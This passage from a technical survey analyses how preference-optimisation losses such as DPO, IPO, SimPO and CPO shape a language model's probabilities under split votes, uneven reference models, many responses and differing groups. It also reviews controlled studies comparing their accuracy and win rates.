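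SimPO's good fit also depends on its settings. Raising β flattens its policy, and raising γ sharpens it. With β = 2 and γ = 0, the probability of A would be 0.60. With β = 10 and γ = 3, which Meng and colleagues used in a later run, it would be 0.58. For CPO, the ratio of λ to β matters most. At β = 0.1, reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of A from 0.72 to 0.86, and reducing λ to 0.01 raises it to 0.999.

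The next table keeps the settings fixed and varies the vote. It gives the probability of A at the optimum.

| Share preferring A | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 | SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | CPO, β = 0.1, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 70% | 0.9998 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 90% | over 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 1 | 1 |

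At these settings, SimPO is close to the human split at 70% but understates a 90% majority. No value of τ makes IPO match every split. At τ = 0.25, it is close for narrow majorities (0.69 for a 70% share) but gives only 0.83 for a 90% share. Only DPO at β = 1 matches every split, and CPO comes close because its likelihood term dominates.

### An uneven starting point

These results for DPO and IPO assume an even reference model, which *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* describes as practically impossible for language models. At the optimum, DPO adds logit(p)/β to the reference model's log-odds and IPO adds (2p − 1)/(2τ), whatever the starting point. The optima of SimPO and CPO do not depend on the starting model.

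| Probability of A at the optimum, 70–30 vote | A starts at 0.10 | A starts at 0.50 | A starts at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.9998 | 0.99998 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| CPO, β = 0.1, λ = 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

If A starts at a probability of 0.10, a model trained with either IPO or DPO at β = 1 still gives the minority's answer a higher probability. Accuracy and fidelity can therefore favour different values of β. A small β leads the model to favour the majority's answer from almost any starting point, but it nearly eliminates the minority's answer. Setting β = 1 preserves the minority's share only if the two answers start out equally likely.

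Slocum and colleagues trace this conflict to the KL penalty, which uses a single weight to reward the policy both for spreading its probability and for writing what the reference model would write. They give the spread its own weight, α, so the optimum raises the vote shares to the power 1/α and the reference probabilities to the power β/α. With α = 1, β = 0.1 and a reference probability of 0.90 for A, the optimal probability of A on the 70–30 question is 0.74, compared with 0.95 when both weights are 1. The reference model still has a small influence, so the result matches the vote shares exactly only if the reference model gives both answers equal probability or β is zero.

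### Unanimous votes and majority labels

If everyone prefers A, logit(p) is infinite and the optimal DPO policy never gives B, however large β is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to fix this weakness.

DPO's KL penalty gradually loses its effect as people approach agreement. To hold A's probability at 0.90 with an even reference model, β must be 1 when 90% of people prefer A, 2.1 when 99% do, and 3.1 when 99.9% do, and it grows without limit as the share approaches 100%. With IPO, τ = 0.23 keeps A at or below 0.90 however people vote. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also checked the argument numerically, using three answers and one vote on each pair, with one answer winning both of its comparisons. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on that answer at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the even reference model as the penalty increased.

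SimPO and CPO have no finite optimum on unanimous votes for A either. CPO's likelihood term does not give it one, because that term is a log loss and is also lowest when π(A) = 1. IPO does have a finite optimum, at π(A) = σ(1/(2τ)), or 0.993 when τ = 0.1.

A dataset can look unanimous even when people disagree, because each question's votes may have been replaced with the majority's answer. If so, every question has p = 1 in the loss, and IPO gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.993 whether the original vote was 51–49 or 99–1. On a 70–30 question, this leaves the policy 0.90 nats from the human split. That is better than DPO, whose distance tends to infinity, but much worse than the 0.12 nats IPO reaches with the individual votes. A finite margin limits how extreme the model becomes, but no setting of τ can recover the information about disagreement that the labels have lost.

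If 1,000 similar questions each split people 70–30 in favour of A over B, keeping one random vote per question gives about 700 labels for A and 300 for B, while keeping the majority's answer gives 1,000 for A. A model can still learn the 70–30 split from the random votes if it generalises across the questions, but not if it memorises each question separately, because each has only one vote and so appears unanimous.

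### IPO as classification with soft labels

In *C-3DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation of why IPO's margin stays finite. They treat the policy as a classifier that predicts which of two responses wins, with σ(βh) as its probability for the recorded winner. DPO trains this classifier with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, and a hard label of 1, which σ(βh) can reach only if h is infinite.

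Changing the label to σ(1/2), or about 0.62, and the loss to the squared difference between the log-odds of the prediction and those of the label gives IPO. The log-odds of the label are 1/2, so the loss is (βh − 1/2)², which is IPO with β in place of τ. This amounts to assuming that about 62% of people would agree with each recorded winner, regardless of how people actually voted on that pair.

Asadi and colleagues conclude that the soft label prevents the infinite margin and that the squared loss is unnecessary. Their alternative is Eric Mitchell's conservative DPO, which keeps DPO's cross-entropy but uses a label below 1. The two-answer example supports their conclusion. With β = 0.1 and a label of 0.62, conservative DPO has the same 5-nat optimum as IPO on a unanimous vote, and on a 70–30 vote it gives A a probability of 0.877, compared with IPO's 0.881.

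Where vote shares are known, they can replace the uniform label of 0.62, which only limits the margin. The classifier's prediction for each pair then stops at the actual vote share, as *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* explains. But the prediction is σ(βh), so β separately determines how strongly the policy favours A. At β = 0.1, a label of 0.70 still leads to a policy that gives A 0.9998 of the time.

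### What early stopping changes

Developers rarely train to full convergence, and for DPO the stopping point makes a large difference. With plain gradient descent on s, β = 0.1, a learning rate of 1 and an even start, each step increases s by β(p − σ(βs)), which is 0.02 on the first step for a 70–30 vote. The policy matches the human split early in training, giving A a probability of 0.70 after 45 steps, but then moves past it and reaches about 0.99 after 400.

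DPO's probabilities on other questions match their vote splits at nearly the same time. After the same 45 steps, it gives the majority answer a probability of 0.55 on a question with a 55% majority and 0.85 on one with a 90% majority. This happens because s grows in proportion to p − ½ early in training, and logit(p) is also nearly proportional to p − ½ for close votes. Stopping DPO at the right time can therefore give roughly faithful probabilities on many questions at once, even though its optimum is extreme. At the same learning rate, SimPO and CPO have essentially converged by step 45, so the assumption of full convergence matters much less for them.

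Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept early stopping as an extra safeguard against overfitting, and Asadi and colleagues say it keeps models trained on hard labels from fitting those labels completely. Early stopping has three limits in the two-answer case.

With majority labels, the probability is 0.89 for every question after 45 steps, whatever the original vote. Stopping early keeps the probabilities moderate, but it can't restore the differences between questions.

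An uneven reference model can also keep the policy from ever matching the human split. If A starts at 0.90 and 70% of people prefer it, DPO raises its probability from the first step, so the policy never passes through 0.70. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* argues more generally that early stopping can reduce the bias but not eliminate it, because the target of training is itself biased.

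Finally, accuracy can't be used to decide when to stop training. If the answers start out equally probable, A becomes the most probable after one step and remains so, which makes answer accuracy the same at steps 1, 45 and 400. Choosing when to stop would require a measure of fidelity and a set of questions with known vote shares. Step 45 has no direct counterpart in a real run, because prompts share the model's parameters and optimisers such as Adam rescale the steps.

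### Longer answers

SimPO's moderate result holds only for very short answers, because its loss fixes the gap per token. Suppose the two answers are each 100 tokens long and are still the only possible ones. The optimal average gap is still 0.715 nats per token, so the gap between the total log-probabilities is about 72 nats. The odds in favour of A are about 10³¹ to 1, and the KL divergence from the human split rises from 0.002 to 21 nats. Even if a single word expresses the whole difference of opinion, SimPO divides that word's contribution by 100, so the gap on that word must be about 72 nats to produce the same average.

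The optimal total gaps for DPO and IPO do not depend on answer length, so they remain at 8.47 and 2 nats if the reference model still gives both answers equal probability. At these settings, SimPO is less extreme than DPO for answers of up to 11 tokens and more extreme for longer ones. CPO also keeps its result of 0.72 in this example, because both of its terms use total log-probabilities. The four losses can therefore rank differently on multiple-choice questions than on long written answers.

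| Length of both answers | SimPO's total gap (nats) | Probability of A under SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| 5 tokens | 3.6 | 0.97 |
| 10 tokens | 7.2 | 0.9992 |
| 100 tokens | 71.5 | about 1 − 10⁻³¹ |

Differences in length also make a reference model much less likely to give two responses equal probability. Xiao, Li and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities under two reference models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B (*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*). One response was usually far more probable than the other, although a reward model's preferences between them were much more balanced. They suspect that differences in length are the reason.

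A difference in length can outweigh even DPO's sharpening. Suppose 70% of people prefer B, but B has 20 more tokens than A and each extra token lowers its log-probability by 1 nat, so the reference model favours A by 20 nats. At β = 0.1, DPO's optimum shifts the log-odds towards B by 8.47 nats, which leaves A ahead by 11.5 nats. The policy then gives A, the minority's choice, a probability of 0.99999, even though the policy's implied preference probability for B is exactly 0.70.

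## Mathematical results for many responses and differing groups

If only two answers are possible, any probability that the rejected answer loses goes to the chosen one. A real model can write countless responses to a prompt, most of which nobody has compared. The preference terms of all four losses depend only on the two labelled responses, so they don't determine how much total probability those two keep.

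### How probability can leave both responses

Suppose a model can answer a question with "No", "Never" or "Yes", each one token long, and starts by giving each a probability of one third. Annotators prefer "No" to "Never", and nobody compares either with "Yes". With τ = 0.1, IPO's target is a gap of 5 nats between the log-probabilities of "No" and "Never", which makes "No" 148 times as probable. Many policies have exactly this gap, including the two in the table.

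| | Start | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | 0.333 | 0.662 | 0.00005 |
| "Never" (rejected) | 0.333 | 0.004 | 0.0000003 |
| "Yes" (unlabelled) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.99995 |
| DPO loss, β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| IPO loss, τ = 0.1 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| SimPO loss, β = 2, γ = 1 | 1.31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| CPO loss, β = 0.1, λ = 1 | 1.79 | 0.89 | 10.5 |

Both policies rank the labelled pair correctly, but Policy 2 nearly always answers "Yes", the opposite of what annotators chose. Read as a reward model, Policy 2 implies that 73% of people prefer "Yes" to "No", although nobody was asked to compare the two.

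IPO's bounded margin does not distinguish the two policies, because it fixes the difference between two log-probabilities but not their level. The IPO loss is zero for both, although KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.44 nats for Policy 1 and 1.10 nats for Policy 2. CPO's likelihood term depends on the level, and adds 0.41 to the loss of Policy 1 and 10 to that of Policy 2.

### Why training can lead there

If every response had its own adjustable score, training on this one pair would always raise the probability of "No". In a language model, however, responses share parameters. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where the probability of chosen responses falls while the loss improves, and traces it to the shared parameters.

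A very small model reproduces the effect. Suppose it stores one number for how negative each answer is: 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". An answer's score is its number times u, which starts at zero and is the only value training can change. Training can put "No" above "Never" only by making u negative, which lowers both scores and raises that of "Yes". At u = −5, the gap reaches IPO's target and the result is Policy 2. A smaller target limits the damage but does not prevent it. With τ = 1, the target is 0.5 nats, and the probability of "No" still falls from 0.33 to 0.23.

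In the same model, CPO keeps "No" at 0.35, but "Never" ends up at 0.42, so the policy ranks the pair wrongly. This model is too rigid to satisfy both of CPO's terms. Real models store thousands of numbers per token, so the conflict can be milder, but *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also derives a trade-off between the probability of the chosen response and its margin over the rejected one.

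Razin and colleagues' theorem for one-token responses replaces the single number with a vector for each token. The chosen token's probability is more likely to fall if its vector points in a similar direction to the rejected token's, or if other probable tokens align with the difference between the two vectors. The best-aligned tokens gain the most probability. The proof assumes that the model's internal states can be adjusted freely and that training steps are infinitely small. It covers any loss that depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, including DPO and IPO. When Razin and colleagues trained real models to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply.

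For longer responses, the similarity score uses the sum of the model's internal states over each response. The score is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared norm of the chosen response's sum. Displacement was worse on pairs with higher scores, and in those pairs the rejected response was often the longer one. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how gradients from one pair change the probabilities of related responses in other pairs, and suggests this as a further cause of displacement.

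The logarithm in the DPO loss adds to the imbalance. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) considers a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. At that point, lowering the rejected probability by a small amount reduces the loss four times as much as raising the chosen probability by the same amount. The paper also maps the loss after adding a likelihood term like CPO's to DPO. When this term has a weight of 0.01 or 0.1, the loss still behaves like DPO's. A weight of 1 favours raising the chosen response's probability, and a weight of 10 favours policies far from the reference model. CPO's protection therefore depends on λ, the weight of its likelihood term, which is 1 by default.

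### When no set of scores fits the votes

With three or more responses, the Bradley-Terry model may also be unable to reproduce the preference rates. For example, if 60% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the model requires that 78% prefer A to C, so it cannot fit the data if only 60% do.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove what Bradley-Terry training converges to in such a case. Apart from constants, the expected loss is

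Σ w(y, y′) · KL(true preference between y and y′ ‖ fitted preference)

where w(y, y′) is the share of comparisons that involve that pair. The result is called a KL projection, meaning the Bradley-Terry model closest to the data by this measure. If the true preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, training recovers them exactly. In the example, with equally frequent comparisons, the fitted rates are 53%, 63% and 67%, and all three are wrong. If the dataset compares A with C ten times as often as the other pairs, the fit becomes 50%, 60% and 61%, although nobody has changed their mind.

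DPO minimises the same loss with βh as the score difference, so the result also holds for a policy that can represent any scores. The policy amplifies the error. At β = 0.1, with a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, the fitted 53% gives odds of 4 to 1 for A against B, whereas the true 60% would give 58 to 1.

A good fit to the Bradley-Terry model is not necessarily evidence about people's preferences. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model always fits if, for each prompt, the winners come from one source and the losers come independently from another, such as a strong model and a weak one. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the winners' source to its probability under the losers' source.

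Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how badly preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model by adding up the log-odds of preference around a loop, from A to B to C and back to A. Under Bradley-Terry the sum is zero, and in the example it is 0.85. The triangle-curl is the average of the squared sum over random triples. If the vote shares and the model's predictions stay away from 0 and 100%, a positive triangle-curl keeps DPO's loss above the best possible value, however large the network is. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) studies the case where a score does fit the preferences but the policy cannot represent it.

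Wills and colleagues also bound the effect on accuracy, using a measure equivalent to reward accuracy. The shortfall from the best achievable accuracy is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. In the example, if the dataset samples all three responses equally often, their bounds allow a shortfall of up to 12 percentage points. But the fitted rates of 53%, 63% and 67% all favour the response that the majority prefers, so the actual shortfall is zero even though the misfit distorts the probabilities.

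### Groups with different preferences

Pooling votes from different groups can produce preferences that no single score can fit, even if each group follows its own Bradley-Terry model. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) analyse DPO on such pooled preferences, assuming unlimited data and responses sampled from a fixed distribution. They show that the higher a response's normalised Borda count, the more its probability grows relative to the reference model. This count is the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to an alternative sampled from the same distribution, and IPO maximises it explicitly.

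The count depends on which alternatives the dataset contains, and more data does not remove this dependence. In one of their examples, two groups of equal size assign rewards to three responses. The first group's rewards are 6, 1 and 4, and the second group's are 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward, 5, compared with 4.5 for the first and 4 for the third. When the dataset samples the first two responses equally often, DPO ranks the second response highest if the third makes up 2% of the samples, but ranks the first highest if the third makes up 4%.

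The flip is possible because the pooled vote between the first two responses is nearly tied, at 49.8% to 50.2%. The flip changes which response DPO favours but barely changes the probabilities. At β = 0.1 with an even reference model, the odds of the first response against the second rise from 0.96 to 1.01.

Another of their examples has much larger effects on the distribution. Three equally large groups rate short, medium and long summaries.

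| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Rewards, group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Rewards, group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability that maximises average reward with a KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 49% | 2% | 49% |
| Probability under DPO, β = 0.1 | 32% | 36% | 32% |

Medium has the lowest average reward but wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each alternative, so DPO favours it. Shirali and colleagues count this as a failure, which it is if the goal is the highest average reward. But each length is the favourite of exactly a third of people, and DPO's policy is much closer to that distribution than the policy that is optimal for average reward.

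They found a similar conflict in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. The Borda count and the average reward put different answers first, and moving 20% of the sampling probability changed the Borda winner. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies the worst-case loss of average utility from aggregating such preferences. For RLHF, that loss has no upper limit if the two responses in a comparison do not come independently from the same distribution.

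### How sampling changes IPO's optimum

For IPO, the effect of sampling has an exact formula. If both responses in each pair come independently from a distribution μ, the optimal policy is proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats μ) / τ)

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* to test whether better responses get higher probabilities. They prove that no fixed μ guarantees that a response that beats every other one in a majority vote will get the highest probability. Suppose 51% prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. With uniform sampling and an even reference model, IPO at τ = 0.1 makes B 3.4 times as probable as A, because B beats C by such a large margin. A is the most probable response only if C makes up less than 2.5% of the samples.

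A suitable μ exists whenever there is such a winner, but which μ is suitable depends on preferences that developers do not know in advance. For some consistent rankings, no μ that includes every response makes IPO reproduce the whole order. This problem does not arise if preferences get stronger with distance in the ranking, so that the majority for A over C is at least as large as those for A over B and B over C. Bradley-Terry preferences have this property, so IPO keeps their order under any sampling.

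Even when sampling does not change the ranking of the responses, it affects how extreme the policy becomes. Suppose 70% prefer A to B, and a poor response C loses to B 98% of the time and to A 99% of the time, as Bradley-Terry scores predict. The table gives the odds of A against B at the optimum, with a reference model that gives the responses equal probability.

| Share of samples that are C | IPO, τ = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.1 |
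|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 |
| 10% | 6.1 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 |
| Almost none | 7.4 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 |

When most alternatives are poor, A and B both win nearly all their comparisons, so their Borda counts are close. Chen, He and colleagues prove more generally that sampling higher-ranked responses more often widens the gaps between good ones, under a condition that holds when a few responses are good and many are poor. A value of τ that gives faithful probabilities on one dataset may therefore not do so on another with the same preferences. DPO's odds stay constant here only because the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

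Sampling matters even more when developers train in rounds, with each policy generating the next round's responses. If updates are too aggressive, the policy can collapse onto the top response, or oscillate when majority preferences form a cycle.

### Forward and reverse KL

Reinforcement learning on the KL-penalised reward minimises the reverse divergence, KL(π‖π_opt), between the policy π and the theoretical optimum π_opt. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* that a generalised form of DPO instead follows the gradient of the forward divergence, KL(π_opt‖π). Both divergences are zero when π equals π_opt, so the direction matters only if the model cannot represent π_opt.

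For example, take the 49%, 2% and 49% target from the summary example, and suppose a model can only produce distributions of the form (1 − q)², 2q(1 − q) and q². Minimising the forward divergence gives 25%, 50% and 25%. Minimising the reverse divergence gives roughly 96%, 4% and 0%, or the mirror image. Both results are almost 0.5 from the target in total variation, but the most probable response is the worst one under the forward divergence and one of the two best under the reverse divergence.

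The theorem applies to ordinary DPO only with two qualifications. First, with DPO's usual placement of β, the target is the optimum at β = 1, and the divergence compares it with a flattened policy proportional to π^β · π_ref^(1−β). Second, the theorem assumes soft labels from a reward model and that the number of responses compared per prompt grows without limit. With only one labelled pair per prompt, probability can move to unlabelled responses without raising the loss, as in Policy 2, whereas a true forward divergence would penalise that policy for almost eliminating "No".

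Ji and colleagues give some evidence of the forward pattern in practice. On 256 sampled completions of one film-review prompt, the DPO policy gave too much probability to responses that were unlikely under the reference model. Results from a single prompt are weak evidence of a general tendency.

### When DPO and RLHF agree

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives only if, for every pair,

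m_ref > −(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) / β

The condition fails if the reference model favours the rejected response too strongly for the reward difference to overcome. But the algebra behind DPO holds whichever response the optimum ranks first. In the earlier example, where the minority's answer has a 20-nat head start, the condition fails, but DPO trained on the full vote and RLHF with the matching reward still share an optimum, which leaves that answer ahead. The inequality is better understood as the condition for this shared optimum to rank the chosen response first.

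The two methods do differ on pairs with unanimous labels, where DPO has no finite optimum. Yang, Zhang and colleagues warn that the weakening gradient can stall training before the chosen response overtakes the rejected one, but at β = 0.1 the gradient still has 24% of its initial strength after the chosen response has made up a 20-nat deficit. Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization, extends the RLHF objective with constraints that favour the chosen response. It is a different method from Contrastive Preference Optimization, which is also abbreviated CPO.

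### Exact optima and short training runs

Most of these theorems assume that the policy exactly minimises its loss and that there are enough votes to know every preference rate. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, tested this setting with three responses whose ideal probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. DPO and IPO both put nearly all the probability on the first response, but Hu and colleagues had set the regularisation strength (β in DPO, τ in IPO) to 0.00001. With a reference model that gives all three responses equal probability, the exact optimum for IPO at τ = 0.1 is 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. DPO gives the first response 0.999 at β = 0.1 and matches the ideal probabilities exactly at β = 1.

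They also prove that no loss in a broad family containing DPO and IPO can both improve a poor reference model on some prompts and leave it unchanged where it is already ideal. For example, if the reference model already matches a 70–30 split in preferences, DPO at β = 1 raises the probability of the majority's answer from 0.70 to 0.84.

When a dataset has one label per pair and one pair per prompt, as real datasets often do, DPO's limiting solution does not depend on the reference model. Hu and colleagues attribute the reference model's influence in practice to constraints such as early stopping and weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. A Borda count for a single prompt is also not very informative if the dataset contains only one comparison for that prompt. The model has to infer the missing comparisons from other prompts, and theorems that treat each prompt separately do not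 describe how a large network does this.

Razin and colleagues analyse the path of training rather than its end point, so their analysis comes closer to describing a short run. But it predicts the direction of change at each moment, and the total change still depends on the number and size of the steps. In the "No" and "Never" model, with gradient descent on u, DPO at β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1, the probability of "No" falls from 0.11 after about 20 steps to 0.00005 after about 115. Preference accuracy on the pair is 100% at both points.

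## Controlled comparisons of accuracy

The exact optima in the previous sections do not show whether the choice of loss changes accuracy in an ordinary training run. Testing this requires training the same model on the same preference pairs and changing only the loss. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) does this for DPO and 19 alternatives, including IPO, SimPO and CPO.

Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter (1.5B) version of Qwen 2.5, an open model family, five times with each loss, using different random seeds. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems. Li then measured the share of 1,319 test problems on which the model's final number was correct. This is a form of answer accuracy, because the model always wrote its most probable next token.

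If all 20 losses were equally good, comparing the other 19 with DPO at the usual 5% significance threshold would still produce about one false positive on average. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.26%. At this threshold, no alternative was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 percentage points.

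| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 0.5B model | 1.5B model, mean of five runs | 7B model, required format | 7B model, flexible format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.4 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.2 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| CPO | not tested | 51.4 | not tested | not tested |

### How much the test could detect

The losses may not be equally good, even though there was no reliable improvement. ORPO, which like CPO combines a preference term with a likelihood term and has no reference model, came first with 53.9%. Its lead of 4.1 points over DPO had a p-value of 0.013, which did not meet the corrected threshold. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is typical of these results, a difference has to be about 7 points for five seeds to detect it with 80% probability, so Li's claim that five seeds are enough to detect a 1-point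 difference with that probability cannot be right.

IPO may have a small real advantage on this task. It led DPO by 2.6 points in the five-seed study and by 3.2 points in a separate three-seed comparison, where its worst run beat DPO's best. CPO's lead of 1.7 points is well within the noise.

The seeds are another weakness. Li found that a software bug had kept the seed from changing the order of the training data, fixed it, and reran part of the study. In the comparison of 20 losses, 12 still had the same final loss value in all five runs. Yet the reported accuracy of every loss varies between runs, so it is unclear what the standard deviations measure.

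SimPO's last place is probably due largely to its settings. Li describes the settings as each method's published defaults, but ran SimPO with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5. Li's values require a lead (γ/β) of 5 nats per token, so the typical token of the chosen response would have to be 148 times as probable as that of the rejected one. With Li's values, a pair with a lead of 0.5 nats per token still has 98% of its initial gradient weight, compared with 68% at β = 2 and γ = 1, so training continues to give heavy weight to pairs that the model has already learned.

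### Scale, task and answer format

With the 7B model, the order changed, and SimPO came first with 85.8%. Li concludes that rankings from small models do not predict those of larger ones. But the reversal depends on how answers are scored. The main score counts only answers in the required format. Under a more flexible rule, which also accepts numbers written in other ways, DPO comes first with 85.0% and SimPO last of the three with 81.0%.

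The 7B results are also effectively single runs, because the software fault made repeated runs identical. With 1,319 questions, SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO in the required format is only about 1.4 standard errors. Li trained the 7B model with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. LoRA made little difference at 3B, so it is unlikely to explain the change in the methods' ranking.

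Format matters even more for the 3B model. Before preference training, it scored 10.7% when answers had to follow the required format and 62.9% under the flexible rule. In the original runs, DPO led SimPO by 9.6 points with the required format but by only 2.4 under the flexible rule, so most of the apparent difference in mathematical ability came from how the models formatted their answers.

On tasks outside the training data, the differences nearly disappeared. Li tested five of the 1.5B models on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder competition problems, and their scores differed by at most 0.54 points. SimPO scored 26.7% and DPO 26.5%. Average scores on three general reasoning tests differed by at most 0.47 points.

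According to Li, model scale affects accuracy by about 50 points, the broad type of training by 10, sampling new answers during training by 9, and the loss function by 1. The 50-point effect mostly reflects better starting models, since accuracy before preference training was already 75.8% at 7B, compared with 19.6% at 0.5B. The 1-point effect is hard to reconcile with Li's own results, where 15.7 points separate the best and worst of the 20 losses. It is a reasonable estimate only for the losses that performed much like DPO.

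### Win rates on two base models

Unlike GSM8K problems, most chatbot prompts have no single correct answer. AlpacaEval 2, a common test for such prompts, uses a judge model to compare a model's responses to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Judges tend to favour long responses, so the test also reports a length-controlled win rate.

When Meng and colleagues introduced SimPO in 2024, they compared it with DPO, IPO, CPO and five other losses on four models. Two had undergone only supervised fine-tuning on public data (the "base" setting), and two were the developers' finished chat models (the "instruct" setting). SimPO had the highest length-controlled win rate on all four, leading DPO by up to 6.4 points. IPO and CPO scored below DPO on all four.

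In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later generated new responses with the models that Meng and colleagues had released, and used a newer model, GPT-4.1, to judge the responses.

| Length-controlled win rate (%) | DPO | IPO | SimPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base, Meng and colleagues | 18.2 | 14.4 | 22.0 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3-8B base, Pang and colleagues | 9.37 | 5.89 | 6.92 | 4.25 |
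| Mistral-7B base, Meng and colleagues | 15.1 | 11.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 |
| Mistral-7B base, Pang and colleagues | 5.14 | 5.45 | 4.30 | 4.04 |

SimPO went from leading DPO to trailing it on both models. Since the trained models were the same, the reversal must have come from the new responses or the new judge. SimPO kept its lead on the instruct version of Llama-3, with 24.7% against 19.5% for DPO, and was still slightly ahead on Mistral without the length adjustment.

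Few of the gaps in the newer results are clearly larger than chance would produce. Pang and colleagues report standard errors of 1.0 to 1.3 points on Llama-3 and 0.7 to 0.8 on Mistral. If the two models in each comparison are treated as independent, DPO's lead on Llama-3 is 3.0 standard errors over CPO, 2.0 over IPO and 1.4 over SimPO. On Mistral, even the largest gap, between IPO and CPO, is only 1.4 standard errors. These figures are rough because the reported errors match the formula for the unadjusted win rate and all the models answered the same prompts. The errors also cover only the choice of prompts. Each loss was used to train only one model, so it is unknown how much a second training run would have changed the order.

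How the pairs are used can matter as much as the loss. Pang and colleagues' own method trains DPO on the pairs that differ clearly in quality, from easiest to hardest, then applies supervised fine-tuning to the chosen responses in the closest pairs. On Llama-3 this raised the length-controlled win rate from 9.4% to 14.4%, a gain about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the four losses.

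### Unequal tuning

Pang and colleagues did not tune the four losses themselves but used the settings that Meng and colleagues chose. *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists search ranges that follow Meng and colleagues' strategy: three values of β for DPO, three for CPO with λ fixed at 1, four values of τ for IPO, and twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO, each with a search over learning rates. This gave three to four times as many chances to find a good setting for SimPO as for each of the other losses.

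Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, searched hyperparameters more widely. They tuned eight losses, including DPO, IPO and SimPO but not CPO, over at least six values of β and usually several learning rates. Their experiments took about 651 GPU-days. At their best settings, DPO, IPO and SimPO performed similarly.

| Task and measure | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
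|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries by Llama 3.2 3B, win rate (%) | 91.2 | 91.4 | 91.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, average accuracy on six maths tests (%) | 30.2 | 30.0 | 28.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, average accuracy on six maths tests (%) | 32.8 | 32.3 | 31.5 |

The summary results come from 500 comparisons, which give each win rate a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the three are indistinguishable. On the maths tests, SimPO trailed DPO by 1.3 points at both sizes. Preference training itself raised the average by much more, from 22.2% and 24.0% after supervised fine-tuning. SimPO's deficit has no consistent source, coming mostly from GSM8K at 7B and from MinervaMath at 14B.

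These results support the suspicion that Li's settings held SimPO back. Gorbatovski and colleagues, who also worked on maths with the same model family, chose a β of 20 after a search, 200 times Li's value. With that β, SimPO was 4.0 points behind DPO on GSM8K at 7B and 1.5 points behind at 14B, compared with 11.5 points in Li's study. The comparison is indirect because the two studies used different model sizes and training data.

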